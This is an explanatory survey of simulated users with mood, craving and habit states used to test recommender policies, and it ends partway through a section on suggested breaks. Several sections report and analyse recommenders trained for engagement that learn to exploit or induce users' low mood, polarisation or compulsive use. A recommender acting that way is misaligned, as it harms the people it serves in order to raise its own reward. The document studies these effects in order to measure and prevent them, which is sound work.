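# Simulated users with mood, craving and habit states for testing recommender policies

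## How a simulated user can reveal what a recommender has learned

Recommender systems choose what to show a person next, such as a video, a song or a post in a feed. Companies commonly tune them to raise engagement, meaning measured behaviour such as clicks or watch time. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier evidence that changes in displayed content can alter people's behaviour, mood, beliefs and preferences. If a user watches for longer when in a bad mood, a recommender trained on watch time could learn to exploit that mood or cause it.

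What a recommender has learned is hard to check on a live platform, because click logs do not record moods. Some researchers therefore build simulated users, programs that receive recommendations and return behaviour. The relevant ones have a latent state, a variable that affects the user's behaviour but is hidden from the recommender. This state can be affective, representing mood, satisfaction or emotional fatigue, or compulsive, representing craving or habit. A compulsive state can increase use without benefiting the user.

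### The loop between recommender and user

A simulated user has a mood, and the recommender has a policy, a rule for choosing what to show based on what it has observed so far. The policy picks an item, and the item and mood together determine what the user does, such as watching for six minutes. The recommender receives those six minutes as its reward. The mood then changes, partly by chance and partly because of the item, and the next round starts from the new mood. *RECSIM* (Ie, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) presents a general platform built around this loop, in which the recommender receives only the observable part of the user's state, while the code that generates the user's choice receives all of it.

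Reinforcement learning methods search for a good policy in such a loop by trial and error. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) describes recommendation in the usual reinforcement learning terms: the state is the user and their history on the system, the action is the recommended item, the reward is the user's feedback, and the transition is the effect of the recommendation on the state.

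The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much future rewards count. The learner maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward t steps from now. With γ = 0.9, a minute of watch time ten steps away counts for about a third of a minute now; with γ = 0.5, it counts for about a thousandth of a minute. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and the policy is myopic. The learner can also maximise the long-run average reward per step without discounting, which makes hand calculation easier.

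The recommender cannot observe the simulated user's mood directly. *A Tutorial Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this variant as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the next state depends on the current state and the action, but the learner cannot measure the state and receives only some output related to it. For a recommender, that output is the click or the watch time. Its policy can use the whole history of recommendations and responses, so it can learn to act on the user's mood without receiving mood as an input.

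### What the experimenter gains

Some reasons for simulating users are practical. *PsyBer-Agent* (2026), a recent simulator with explicit latent states, is motivated by the claim that surveys and live A/B tests are costly, slow and risky. A simulator also lets a researcher train a recommender that may be harmful without exposing real people to it.

The scientific reason for using simulated users is that the experimenter can print their latent state at every step and can also set it. Carroll and colleagues note that a fixed dataset of past interactions cannot show how users would have responded to a different recommender, and that real interactions never provide users' true internal preferences to check against. In *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026), simulated film viewers have a mood as part of their situation, and those in a happy or relaxed mood give higher average ratings than stressed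 or sad ones.

Yao, Halpern and colleagues (2020) used simulated users to evaluate existing recommenders in *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users*. In one test, the simulated users had no tastes and picked at random from the ten items that a large production recommender offered. Each user started from one random item, at about the 50th percentile of popularity on average. The first item picked from the recommender's list was on average 33.5 percentile points more popular. Since the users had no preferences, the increase must have come from the recommender. The users did not have to be realistic for this test; Yao and colleagues treat them as probes.

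Scoring a finished system shows what it does to a given kind of user. To find out whether training for engagement would lead a recommender to act on a user's mood or craving, researchers have to train a policy against simulated users who have those states, and much less work of this kind exists.

### Exploiting a state and inducing it

A recommender can gain engagement from a user's harmful state in two ways. It exploits the state when it shows a user in that state different items because they get more engagement, and the user is worse off as a result. It induces the state when it chooses items that make the state more likely because that state increases later engagement.

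*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) formally defines two kinds of incentive, using graphs of decision problems in which arrows run from causes to effects and the agent's decision and reward are marked. A policy responds to a variable if forcing that variable to another value would change the decision, and a response incentive exists when every optimal policy responds. An instrumental control incentive exists when the decision can change the reward by way of the variable, which is possible only if the graph has a path from the decision through the variable to the reward. In one of the paper's examples, a recommender may raise its click rate by showing posts that stir strong emotions, if emotional users' clicks are easier to predict.

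A recommender exploits a user's state when it responds to that state in a way that harms the user. The definition includes harm because a music service that plays quieter songs to a tired listener also responds to tiredness, and the listener may be glad of it. A recommender induces a state when it acts on a control incentive, meaning an incentive to influence that state. Whether the best policy does so depends on the relative strength of its incentives. Everitt and colleagues say their graphs cannot compare incentive strengths, but a small calculation can.

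### A two-mood example

This example and its numbers are invented. A user is either calm or low. A neutral item earns 4 minutes of watch time in any mood. A provocative item earns 3 minutes when the user is calm and 6 when the user is low. The next mood is low with probability 0.1 after a neutral item and with probability q after a provocative one. In the first case, q = 0.5 and the recommender observes the mood.

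A policy that always shows the neutral item earns 4.00 minutes per item, with the user low 10% of the time. One that always shows the provocative item keeps the user low half the time and earns 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 6 = 4.50. For the policy that shows the provocative item only to a low user, let x be the long-run share of time in the low mood. Then x = 0.1(1 − x) + 0.5x, so x is 1/6, and the average is 4 × 5/6 + 6 × 1/6 = 4.33 minutes. (The reverse rule, provocative when calm and neutral when low, earns only 3.36.)

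| Policy | Minutes per item, q = 0.5 | Time low, q = 0.5 | Minutes per item, q = 0.3 | Time low, q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always neutral | 4.00 | 10% | 4.00 | 10% |
| Provocative only when low | 4.33 | 17% | 4.25 | 12.5% |
| Always provocative | 4.50 | 50% | 3.90 | 30% |

The "provocative only when low" policy exploits low mood. It also lengthens low spells somewhat, but as a side effect, since it would pick the same items if it were optimized for the current item alone. The "always provocative" policy induces low mood. It loses a minute on every calm user, which makes sense only if the low mood it causes leads to a larger gain later.

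Showing a calm user the provocative item loses 1 minute now and raises the chance of a low mood next time by q − 0.1. If the policy goes on showing provocative items, a low mood adds 3 minutes. The initial loss is therefore worthwhile when 3(q − 0.1) is greater than 1, that is, when q exceeds about 0.43. At q = 0.3 it is not, and exploiting does better, by 4.25 to 3.90. The control incentive exists at both settings, since in both the item affects the mood and the mood affects the minutes. But the best policy depends on q, which the modeller chooses.

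Discounting multiplies the later gain by γ, so at q = 0.5 inducing the mood is worthwhile only if 1.2γ is greater than 1, which requires γ above roughly 0.83. A myopic policy that observes the mood settles on exploiting it.

Hiding the mood from the recommender does not necessarily protect the user, and in this example it can leave them low more often. The recommender can no longer follow "provocative only when low", because the next mood depends only on the last item and past watch times give no further clue. It can still follow "always provocative", which does not require knowing the mood. The best long-run result without observing the mood is the larger of 4.00 and 3 + 3q minutes, so inducing low mood wins from q = 1/3 upwards, a lower threshold than when the mood is observed. At q = 0.4, a recommender that observes the mood does best by exploiting it and leaves the user low 14% of the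 time, while one that cannot observe it does best by inducing it and leaves the user low 40% of the time. Real moods last longer than one item, so watch times would carry some information about them.

### Testing a trained policy

An experimenter can compare a trained policy with the one that the same training would produce if recommendations had no effect on the user's later preferences. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) says that a policy "exploits user tampering" if the two recommend different things in any situation. In the terms used above, this is inducing. For the two-mood user, removing the recommender's influence means fixing the chance of a low mood whatever the item. A recommender that observes the mood then does best with "provocative only when low", so a trained policy that does the same passes the test. "Always provocative"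 fails because it also recommends provocative items to calm users.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also trained a recommender, using simulated users with political leanings instead of moods. A "strong left" user, for example, clicks left-wing articles with probability 0.4 and centrist or right-wing ones with probability 0.1. Seeing articles from the opposing side makes users more likely to click their own side's articles later, up to a probability of 0.75. The recommender used plain Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action in each state, and made 30 recommendations per user. In roughly the first quarter, it identified the user's side. In the second quarter it mostly showed the other side's articles, which the user seldom clicked, and in the second half it showed articles from the user's own side. It did not follow this pattern with centrist users, whom it could not polarise.

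This is a clear case of inducing, but the authors built the polarising effect into their simulated users, in a form they call greatly simplified. The gain was also small. A crude rule that recommended at random for the first ten items and then stayed with the best-performing source achieved similar totals. Still, repeated training runs arrived at the polarising policy.

Making the learner myopic is a less reliable remedy than it seems, according to *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0 and had a learner play a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, so that cooperating reduced its immediate reward and brought a benefit only later. A truly myopic learner should never cooperate, but Q-learning sometimes did. So did population-based training, which runs several learners side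 by side and regularly overwrites the worst with copies of the best. That selection step rewards effects that build up over time, whatever each learner's discount factor. In a toy news recommender, population-based training made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. Krueger and colleagues stress that some drift is built into that simulation, so only the increase counts as evidence.

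### A second score beside engagement

Engagement alone doesn't show which of these policies are better for the user. In the two-mood example, "always provocative" gets the most engagement, and the six minutes from a user in a low mood count the same as any other six minutes. A simulation therefore needs a welfare measure, which scores how well the simulated user fares and is kept separate from the reward.

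Carroll and colleagues show that a recommender can get more engagement while serving users' original preferences worse. They trained a myopic and a far-sighted recommender on simulated users whose preferences shift with what they see. The far-sighted one got more engagement, 7.49 against 5.71. But when the researchers scored the same chosen items by the users' initial preferences, the far-sighted recommender got −0.08 and the myopic one 1.99. Scored by the preferences users would have developed under random recommendations, they got −1.09 and 2.01 respectively. When the researchers added both scores to the training reward, the far-sighted recommender's engagement fell to 5.28, while its score rose to 6.21 on initial preferences and 4.57 on preferences under random recommendations. The researchers say they chose a set-up in which a far-sighted recommender would act on its incentive to shift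 preferences. Their results show that engagement can hide such a shift, but don't measure how often this happens.

The choice of welfare measure is contested. A user's starting preferences are a poor standard once the user has learned to like something new. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of what an AI system should aim for when it can influence what people want, and finds that each either can permit undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

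Someone still has to decide how much a low mood counts against watch time, even though moods look simpler because few people want to be low. Suppose that in the two-mood example, with q = 0.5, each watched minute adds one unit of value for the user and each item watched in a low mood subtracts w units. If w is below 0.5, "always provocative" is the best policy for both the user and the platform. If w is between 0.5 and 5, "provocative only when low" is best for the user, and if w is above 5, the user does best with neutral items throughout.

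## How mood, craving and habit are written as equations

The two-mood user had a rule for how mood changes, a link from mood to watch time, and a separate welfare score. Published models of craving, adaptation and habit also have an equation for how the state changes, but some do not link the state to behaviour, and others do not include a separate welfare measure.

### The craving stock

The standard equation for craving comes from economics. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, described addiction by means of a stock that consumption fills and time drains. They counted television and music among the things people become addicted to. They worked in continuous time; in discrete steps the equation is

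S(t+1) = (1 − δ)S(t) + C(t)

where C(t) is consumption at step t, S(t) is the craving stock, and δ is the share of the stock that fades at each step.

An invented user with δ = 0.2 starts with an empty stock and watches one unit of video per step. The stock rises to 1, then 1.8, then 2.44, and reaches 4.46 after ten units. It can't pass 5 at this rate, because at 5 the amount that fades each step equals the unit added. If the user then stops watching, the stock falls to 1.46 after five steps.

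So far nothing makes this user crave anything. Becker and Murphy name two properties that studies of harmful addictions usually find. Reinforcement means that consuming more now raises later consumption. Tolerance means that a given amount satisfies less when past consumption was higher. In 2001 Gruber and Köszegi, in *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, used a utility function in which the two have separate terms. In simplified letters, with every constant positive, the addictive good gives the user

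v(C, S) = aC − ½bC² + kCS − hS − ½gS²

The first two terms represent ordinary enjoyment with diminishing returns. The user's state is the stock S, which affects behaviour through the craving term kCS. Each unit of stock makes one more unit of consumption worth k more. The last two terms, in h and g, represent direct harm from the stock, which the user suffers even in a step without consumption.

A positive k isn't always enough for addiction, which Becker and Murphy define as consumption now raising consumption later. A user who looks ahead also sees that harm grows faster at a high stock, and this is a reason to cut back. Gruber and Köszegi derive the point at which craving wins. Converted to the stock equation above, their condition is

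k > g · θρ(1 − δ) / (1 − ρ(1 − δ)²)

Here ρ is the user's own discount factor. The extra factor θ applies to everything after the present step, and a value below 1 means that the user gives the present special weight. With δ = 0.2, ρ = 0.9 and θ = 1, the user is addicted only if k exceeds 1.70g. With θ = 0.7, the threshold drops to 1.19g. For a user who ignores the future (ρ = 0), any craving is enough for addiction.

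The modeller can also write consumption directly as a rising function of the stock, without making the simulated user plan like this. Even a straight line produces one of Becker and Murphy's main results. Suppose that the user from the ten-unit example, once left alone, watches 0.3S − 0.4 units per step, or nothing if that is negative. At S = 4 the user watches 0.8 units, which exactly replaces what fades. This is a tipping point, since the stock grows if it is above 4 and shrinks if it is below. Ten units took the stock to 4.46, so this user's watching keeps rising. If the user instead takes a five-step break, the stock falls to 1.46 and the user soon stops watching altogether. Seven units would have left the stock at 3.95 and eight would have taken it to 4.16, so a recommender that gets the user to watch the eighth unit starts a habit that grows when it would otherwise have faded.

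Becker and Murphy call such a tipping point an unstable steady state. If craving weakens at very high stocks, there is also a higher, stable level where growth stops. They therefore expect many people to consume almost none of a highly addictive good, many to consume a sizeable amount, and few to fall in between. They also let stressful events add to the stock directly, through a term Z(t) alongside C(t). In the example, a bad day that adds 0.1 units would push the seven-unit user past the tipping point. A modeller could use this term to let mood affect craving.

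In Becker and Murphy's model, the utility that guides behaviour also measures welfare. Their addicts may be unhappy, for instance after a divorce, but would be unhappier without the good. A simulated user built on this model cannot overuse a platform, because whatever the user watches is assumed to be the best available choice. Gruber and Köszegi keep the stock but set θ below 1, so the user repeatedly overvalues the present, and they judge welfare by the user's long-run preferences, with θ equal to 1. They cite survey evidence that 56 per cent of high-school seniors who smoked said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31 per cent of them had quit by then.

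Gruber and Köszegi's cigarette data could not distinguish their model, in which smokers are time-inconsistent, from Becker and Murphy's, but the models differ on which costs policy should count. In Becker and Murphy's model, policy should count only the costs to other people. With time-inconsistent smokers, it should also count the costs that smokers impose on themselves, which Gruber and Köszegi put at around $30 a pack. A simulated user could therefore reproduce logged behaviour very well without showing which welfare measure to use.

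*Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (Xu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) applies the stock to recommenders, treating watch time as consumption. It fits a utility function with a craving term to viewing logs.

### Tastes that move with what the user sees

*Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) gives equations for three other rules from psychology about how consumption changes a person. The simulated user has a preference vector π, a list of numbers giving the user's taste for each feature of the content, and each item has a feature vector v of the same length. The user's rating of an item is the dot product of the two vectors (multiply feature by feature and add up) plus noise. The state is π, and the rating links it to behaviour. The model has no separate measure of welfare.

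Mere exposure is the tendency to like what one meets often. Curmei and colleagues write it as

π(t+1) = π(t) + k(v(t) − π(t))

where k, between 0 and 1, is now the step size. Each showing moves the user's taste a fixed fraction of the way towards the item, whether or not the user enjoyed it. At k = 0.1, seven showings of the same item close just over half the gap. When the recommender always picked the item with the highest predicted rating, the simulated user's taste converged on a single item, which the recommender then showed again and again. Under random recommendations it hovered around zero.

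Hedonic adaptation is the return of satisfaction to a baseline after a change:

π(t+1) = π(t) + k(π̄ − π(t))

The baseline π̄ is fixed, and the recommended item doesn't appear in the equation. Under this rule alone, a recommender can't change the user's state, so it has no control incentive in Everitt and colleagues' sense. When the rule is combined with mere exposure, the drift towards the baseline limits how far a recommender can lead the user. This drift can be slow. At the step size of 0.01 that Curmei and colleagues used in their combined simulations, adaptation alone takes 69 steps to halve a deviation from the baseline.

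Operant conditioning is the tendency to repeat what turned out well and to avoid what turned out badly. In this case the change depends on surprise, written s:

π(t+1) = π(t) + k|s(t)| · (sign(s(t)) · v(t) − π(t))

A user's taste moves towards an item that is better than expected and towards the opposite of an item that is worse than expected. The expectation is an average of the user's past ratings, with recent ones counting more. Curmei and colleagues' printed formula subtracts the current rating from that average, which would make a disappointing item a positive surprise. The formula matches their description of the effect only if the order is reversed, to rating minus expectation.

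This rule makes the user's interest rise and collapse in cycles. A recommender that always picks the top predicted item finds something the user likes, and the user's taste for it grows. Expectations rise too, until the item can no longer exceed them. A little noise then makes it disappointing. The user's taste shrinks, ratings fall faster than expectations, and each new disappointment shrinks the taste further until the user is bored with everything. Later, some other item beats the lowered expectation and the cycle restarts. Curmei and colleagues know of no psychological evidence for such cycles. They say their formula may be at fault, or a recommender may be a kind of stimulus psychologists haven't studied.

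Their recommender updated its estimate of the user's taste from ratings, but the researchers wrote its selection rules by hand. The simulations therefore don't show what a policy trained for long-run engagement would learn, though they do show that such a policy could gain by changing users' tastes. One hand-written rule recommended only items in the direction in which the estimated taste had just moved. For users with fixed tastes, this rule did worse than a standard one that favours highly rated items but leaves some chance for others. For users subject to mere exposure at k = 0.1, it beat the standard rule on both average rating and the variety of items shown, because it kept their tastes changing. Curmei and colleagues call deliberately shifting preferences arguably undesirable, but neither metric measures it.

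Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2023) criticise the mere-exposure equation in *Ex2Vec*. The equation gives each user only one taste vector, so moving that vector towards the Rolling Stones can move it away from the Beatles, though people often like both. It also doesn't let users tire of an item, but in listening data from the music service Deezer, interest in many new songs rises with the first plays and then declines. *Ex2Vec* therefore tracks familiarity separately for each song. Each past play adds (time since the play + c)^(−d) to the song's familiarity, where the constant c limits how much a very recent play can add. As familiarity grows, interest first rises and then falls.

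In their formula, the weight of past plays also decays more slowly than in the craving stock. With d = 0.5, a common default in models of human memory, and a small c, a play 100 steps ago still counts about a tenth as much as a play one step ago. In a craving stock with δ = 0.2, it counts for almost nothing. Because the state lasts longer, a simulated recommender that gives up some engagement early can benefit from doing so for longer.

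### The same number as craving and as adaptation

A fixed baseline is only one way to write adaptation. In many accounts the baseline moves with experience, so that a person who has had a lot comes to expect a lot. The expectation in Curmei and colleagues' surprise term works like this, and they note that it is closer to the literature on adaptation than to conditioning. A simple moving baseline is

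B(t+1) = (1 − δ)B(t) + δC(t)

The baseline B follows the craving-stock equation with consumption multiplied by δ. If B and the craving stock S both start at zero, B always equals δ times S. With δ = 0.2, the invented user who watched ten units has a craving stock of 4.46 and a baseline of 0.89.

Suppose the next unit is worth 1 to someone with no history. Treating 0.2S as craving raises a user's desire for that unit to 1 + 0.2S, while treating it as a baseline lowers their enjoyment of it to 1 − 0.2S.

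| Moment | Stock S | 0.2 × S | Pull of the next unit, as craving | Enjoyment of the next unit, as adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first unit | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| After ten units | 4.46 | 0.89 | 1.89 | 0.11 |
| After five empty steps | 1.46 | 0.29 | 1.29 | 0.71 |

The state takes the same values in both cases, but its link to behaviour differs, and so does the recommender's incentive. One extra unit today raises the next entry in the fourth column by 0.2, the one after by 0.16, the one after that by 0.128, and so on. If engagement follows the pull, a recommender with a discount factor of 0.9 gains 0.64 units of later engagement by getting the user to watch one more item today, before counting any further watching that this craving causes. If engagement follows enjoyment, the recommender loses 0.64 units and does better to space the items out.

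Researchers study the effect in the adaptation column under the name satiation. In *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (2020), a learner repeatedly chooses among several options. Choosing the same option consecutively lowers its reward by smaller and smaller amounts, and the reward rises back towards its baseline when the learner stops choosing it. The invented user's enjoyment follows the same pattern, falling by 0.20, then 0.16, then 0.13, and recovering during the break.

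A third possible explanation for a rise in watching is mere exposure, in which the user really does come to like an item more after seeing it repeatedly. With k = 0.2 and a user who starts out indifferent, ten showings of an item with a single feature of size 1 raise the user's taste for that feature to 0.89. If this is why watching rose, the rise could be good news.

One person can also combine the craving and adaptation columns. After ten units, the next one would have a pull of 1.89 but give an enjoyment of only 0.11, and watch time would measure only the pull. The combination of reinforcement and tolerance makes the state compulsive.

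### A short pleasure and a long aftermath

In the moving-baseline model, a user who stops watching returns to normal. Opponent-process theory, which the psychologists Solomon and Corbit proposed in 1974, adds a period of feeling worse than normal. An experience triggers a brief positive response, the a-process, and then a weaker but longer negative one, the b-process. If the experience recurs before the b-process has faded, the negative responses add up and the person's usual mood falls.

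Henry, Pedersen and colleagues (2024), in *A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem*, turned the theory into equations like those pharmacologists use for drugs in the body. They wanted to limit how often an AI system repeats an action, but the equations describe a human response. Each experience is a dose that enters a store for the a-process. This store empties at 2 per cent a minute into a second store, for the b-process, which empties at 0.4 per cent a minute. The first store loses half its content in about 35 minutes and the second in about 173. At one dose an hour, the stores settle at averages of 0.83 and 4.17 doses.

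Two S-shaped curves then convert these levels x into effects on mood:

positive effect = x² / (1 + x²)
negative effect = 3x² / (81 + x²)

A b-store of 1 has almost no effect, but a very full one can produce a negative effect three times as large as the largest possible positive effect. Mood follows the positive effect minus the negative one, with a short lag. In Henry and colleagues' simulations, occasional doses benefit the person overall, while frequent doses cause harm.

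That result depends on the curves. If both effects were proportional to the levels in the stores, ten doses would have ten times the total effect of one, however closely they were spaced, and repetition could never make a pleasant activity harmful. The modeller's choice of curve therefore determines, before the simulation runs, whether heavy use can hurt the simulated user.

The two stores are the state, and mood added up over time is the welfare measure, which Henry and colleagues call hedonic utility. But the state doesn't affect behaviour, because the researchers set the frequency of the doses and the simulated person never decides whether to take another. A modeller studying recommenders would have to add that decision, and there are two natural ways to do it. In Henry and colleagues' example of a person eating sweets, the b-process reduces craving for the next one. With that link, a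 user in a long negative phase would leave the platform, and a recommender rewarded for watch time would learn to avoid the phase. A modeller interested in withdrawal would instead assume that the user watches more to feel better. The same recommender could then gain by keeping the user in the negative phase.

### Habit beside planning

The last family of models, which comes from computational research on addiction, treats the user as a learner instead of keeping a running total of consumption. People become addicted to gambling and video games even though no drug acts on the brain. *Addiction beyond pharmacological effects* (Ognibene, Fiore and Gu, 2019) uses a reinforcement-learning model to explore whether the limits of human decision-making in complex environments could be a cause.

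Bolis, Livella and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Benefits and Risks*, build on that work for social media. Their simulated user values each action a in each situation s in two ways and mixes the results:

Q(s, a) = βQ_MB(s, a) + (1 − β)Q_MF(s, a)

The model-free value Q_MF represents habit, which the user learns from past rewards by Q-learning. The model-based value Q_MB represents planning, and the user computes it from an internal model of which situation each action leads to and what reward it brings. A separate setting fixes how many planning calculations the user makes per step, so even a user who relies on planning may plan badly. The weight β sets the balance between the two values, from 0 (pure habit) to 1 (pure planning).

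β is a fixed trait of the user in this formula, and the part that changes with experience is the table of learned values. Choosing by the mixed value is the link to behaviour.

Another invented example shows how such a habit can persist after the reward that created it is gone. Opening an app has long been worth 1 to a user but is now worth −1, and staying away is worth 0. The user's planning value for opening the app drops to −1 at once, while the habit value moves a tenth of the remaining distance towards −1 at each visit. The user makes seven bad visits before staying away if β = 0, four if β = 0.3, and none if β = 0.6. A recommender rewarded for each visit could therefore gain by showing good items early to build up the habit value, then worse ones for as long as the habit lasts.

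Five steps of abstinence removed two thirds of the craving stock, but abstinence doesn't weaken habit in plain Q-learning, because the value of an action doesn't change while the user isn't taking it. The user with β = 0.3 stops with a habitual value of 0.31 and still has it after a break of any length. If tiredness or stress then pushed β down to 0.1, the mixed value of opening the app would be positive again, and the user would return. A modeller who wants habits to fade must add a rule for forgetting.

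Bolis and colleagues measure welfare by the rewards the user receives, including the after-effects of heavy use. They count a user as addicted if the user does not follow the policy that would earn the most reward over time. This broad definition includes users who haven't learned the best policy yet, and would also include someone who stays away from the platform when a little use would be better. Researchers therefore need to separate compulsive use from other mistakes before blaming a recommender for it.

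*Rethinking computational models of addiction* argues that many models of addiction as faulty learning from reward reduce it to a malfunction in brain signalling and neglect the psychological, social and motivational reasons why people use drugs. On this view, the models struggle to predict relapse or recovery. The criticism also applies to a simulated user who opens an app only because of past rewards and a forecast of future ones. Simulating someone who scrolls out of loneliness would require another state, and the modeller would have to decide whether the recommender's choices can affect it.

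## What theoretical models predict when users are tempted or tired

Several groups of researchers have modelled a tempted or tired user together with a platform that picks content to maximise engagement or revenue, then derived the platform's best choice mathematically. The results hold for any user who meets the assumptions, but the assumptions must be simple enough for the model to be solved, so most of these models include only one feature of a tempted or tired user.

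### Staying after having had enough

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, consider a platform that wants its users to be happy but can observe only how long they stay. Two systems control each user's behaviour. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. With probability p, the item appeals to system 1, and the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise system 2, which is deliberate, decides whether to leave.

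System 2 gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it wants to continue with probability q. Every item also costs the user W, the value of whatever else they could be doing. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content and q its span. A user who has had enough still can't leave until an item fails to appeal to system 1, so a session has a wanted part followed by an unwanted part:

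expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Utility here means system 2's utility, which is the welfare measure. System 2 can forecast it, and the user doesn't visit if the forecast is negative. With invented values v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the wanted part averages five items, and moreishness has the following effect.

| Moreishness p | Items per session | Utility per session |
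|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 (no visits) | 0 |

Sessions are longest at p = 10/11, when the user watches 15 items and gains nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the longest sessions always leave the user with no gain if the platform can vary only moreishness. The platform sees engagement rise steadily until the user suddenly quits, and the researchers compare this quitting to going "cold turkey".

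Session length alone doesn't show whether a change helps or harms the user. With no moreishness, raising the span from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the session from five items to ten and the user's utility from 10 to 20. Raising moreishness to 5/6 instead also lengthens the session to ten items, but the user's utility falls from 10 to 5.

Moreish content isn't always bad for the user, since items that are hard to stop watching may also be more enjoyable. If v rises to 3 + p in the example, the user's utility is highest at p = 0.55, while engagement still peaks where utility is zero, now at p = 0.94. In general, Kleinberg and colleagues show that the most engaging content can differ from the best content only because it is more moreish or because it has a longer span and less value per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do. If no available content is very moreish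 and all of it has about the same value, maximising engagement is close to the best the platform can do for its users.

A platform could check which case it is in by surveying users about what they got out of a session. If p is greater than q, then beyond some session length, users who stayed longer will have got less out of it. The platform could also suggest breaks, which give system 2 a chance to decide, so that users who are still interested carry on and those who are stuck leave. Showing more choices on the screen makes it more likely that one will appeal to system 1. If each preview has a 10 per cent chance of doing so, a screen of ten has a 65 per cent chance of containing at least one that does. Tuning the number of choices for engagement therefore tends to give users more choices than is good for them, although Kleinberg and colleagues also construct a case in which it gives them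 too few.

This platform offers the same mix of content whatever condition the user is in, so it can't exploit a state. It can induce a harmful state within a session, because a more moreish mix lengthens the time users spend stuck, but nothing carries over to the next visit. Kleinberg and colleagues say that moreishness lacks some properties of addiction and that habit formation may play a major role in overuse.

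The user's ability to quit also depends on forecasting utility accurately. In the example, a user who believes that p is 0.8 expects a utility of 6 from each session. If p is really 0.95, the user gets −9, and a user who doesn't learn from this keeps coming back.

### Temptation and the outside option

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, ask which items people choose instead of how long they stay. Each item has an enrichment u, the value the user really gets from it, and a temptation v, its immediate appeal. The user picks the option with the highest choice score,

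λu + (1 − λ)v

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that enrichment has in the user's choices. The options include an outside option, meaning whatever the user could do off the platform at that moment. Because temptation affects the choice and adds nothing to the user's benefit, clicks can rank items in the wrong order. Ratings are more reliable under the model's assumptions, since Anwar and colleagues assume that people give enrichment more weight when they rate an item than when they choose it.

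A recommender that had data on every item's enrichment could still fail, because users don't have to accept its recommendations. One of the authors ordered a DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia*, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally watched the film on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

The next table assigns invented numbers to some of the paper's examples, with λ = 0.25. Gambling has an enrichment of 0 and a choice score of 4.5, while studying for an exam has an enrichment of 9 and a choice score of 3.

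| Recommended item | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | User's gain if the alternative is gambling | User's gain if the alternative is studying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 (gambles) | 9 (studies) |
| Popular science show | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cat video | 1 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

Ranking by clicks would put the cat video first and the lecture last. For the gambler, the best recommendation is the popular science show, which is tempting enough to compete. For the student, the best recommendation is the lecture, because the student will ignore it and go back to work. Adding the cat video to either list would harm that user, since both users would choose it.

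Anwar and colleagues propose a recommender that picks the item with the highest expected enrichment in each round, taking into account that the user may choose the outside option instead. They prove that this is optimal over any number of rounds if the platform knows everything except which outside option is currently available, so planning ahead gains nothing. This follows from their assumptions that a user's tastes and self-control never change and that watching an item has no later effect except that the user can't watch it again. If tempting items built up a craving stock, the best item for this round might no longer be the best for the user over time.

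In practice, the recommender must estimate enrichment and temptation from clicks and ratings, and ask users how worthwhile their time off the platform is. Anwar and colleagues tested this recommender on 1,000 simulated users choosing among 250 items and the outside options over 50 rounds. It gave users more enrichment than four alternative recommenders, even when it had to estimate enrichment and temptation. Optimising for engagement can also help users if their alternatives are bad enough. When the platform's items were on average more enriching and less tempting than the outside options, a recommender based on clicks did better for users than one based purely on enrichment, because it kept them away from worse options outside the platform.

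The recommender also beat its rivals in a test based on film ratings from the MovieLens website. The ratings came without click data, so the researchers generated it, fitted their own model to the data, and treated the fitted users as the real ones. The test therefore shows that the method works on people who behave as the model assumes, but not whether film viewers behave that way.

One objection is that such a recommender is paternalistic. Anwar and colleagues reply that it imposes no values beyond the user's own, and that any recommender has to serve either the user's considered goals or their impulses. They suggest letting users choose at the start between their system and an engagement-based one.

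### Tired users and suggested breaks

In both of these models, the user comes to each visit unchanged. Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, let interest run down with use and recover with rest. They borrow the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for populations of predators and prey. The user's rate of visits, E, plays the predator and their interest, z, plays the prey. In simplified letters,

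dE/dt = −αE + βzE(1 − b)
dz/dt = rz(1 − z) − czE(1 − b)

where b is the share of visits at which the platform suggests a break instead of an item. Visits fall off at rate α unless good recommendations, with strength β, keep them up, and recommendations work only as well as the user's interest allows. Interest recovers at rate r towards its maximum of 1, while each item shown uses some of it up, at rate c.

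When interest is high, visits increase, which drains interest, and visits then collapse until interest recovers. The collapse comes some time after the drain, so a platform that waits for visits to fall has waited too long. The swings shrink over time, and the user settles at a steady rate of visits. Saig and Rosenfeld show that the share of breaks that maximises this rate is

b = 1 − 2α/β

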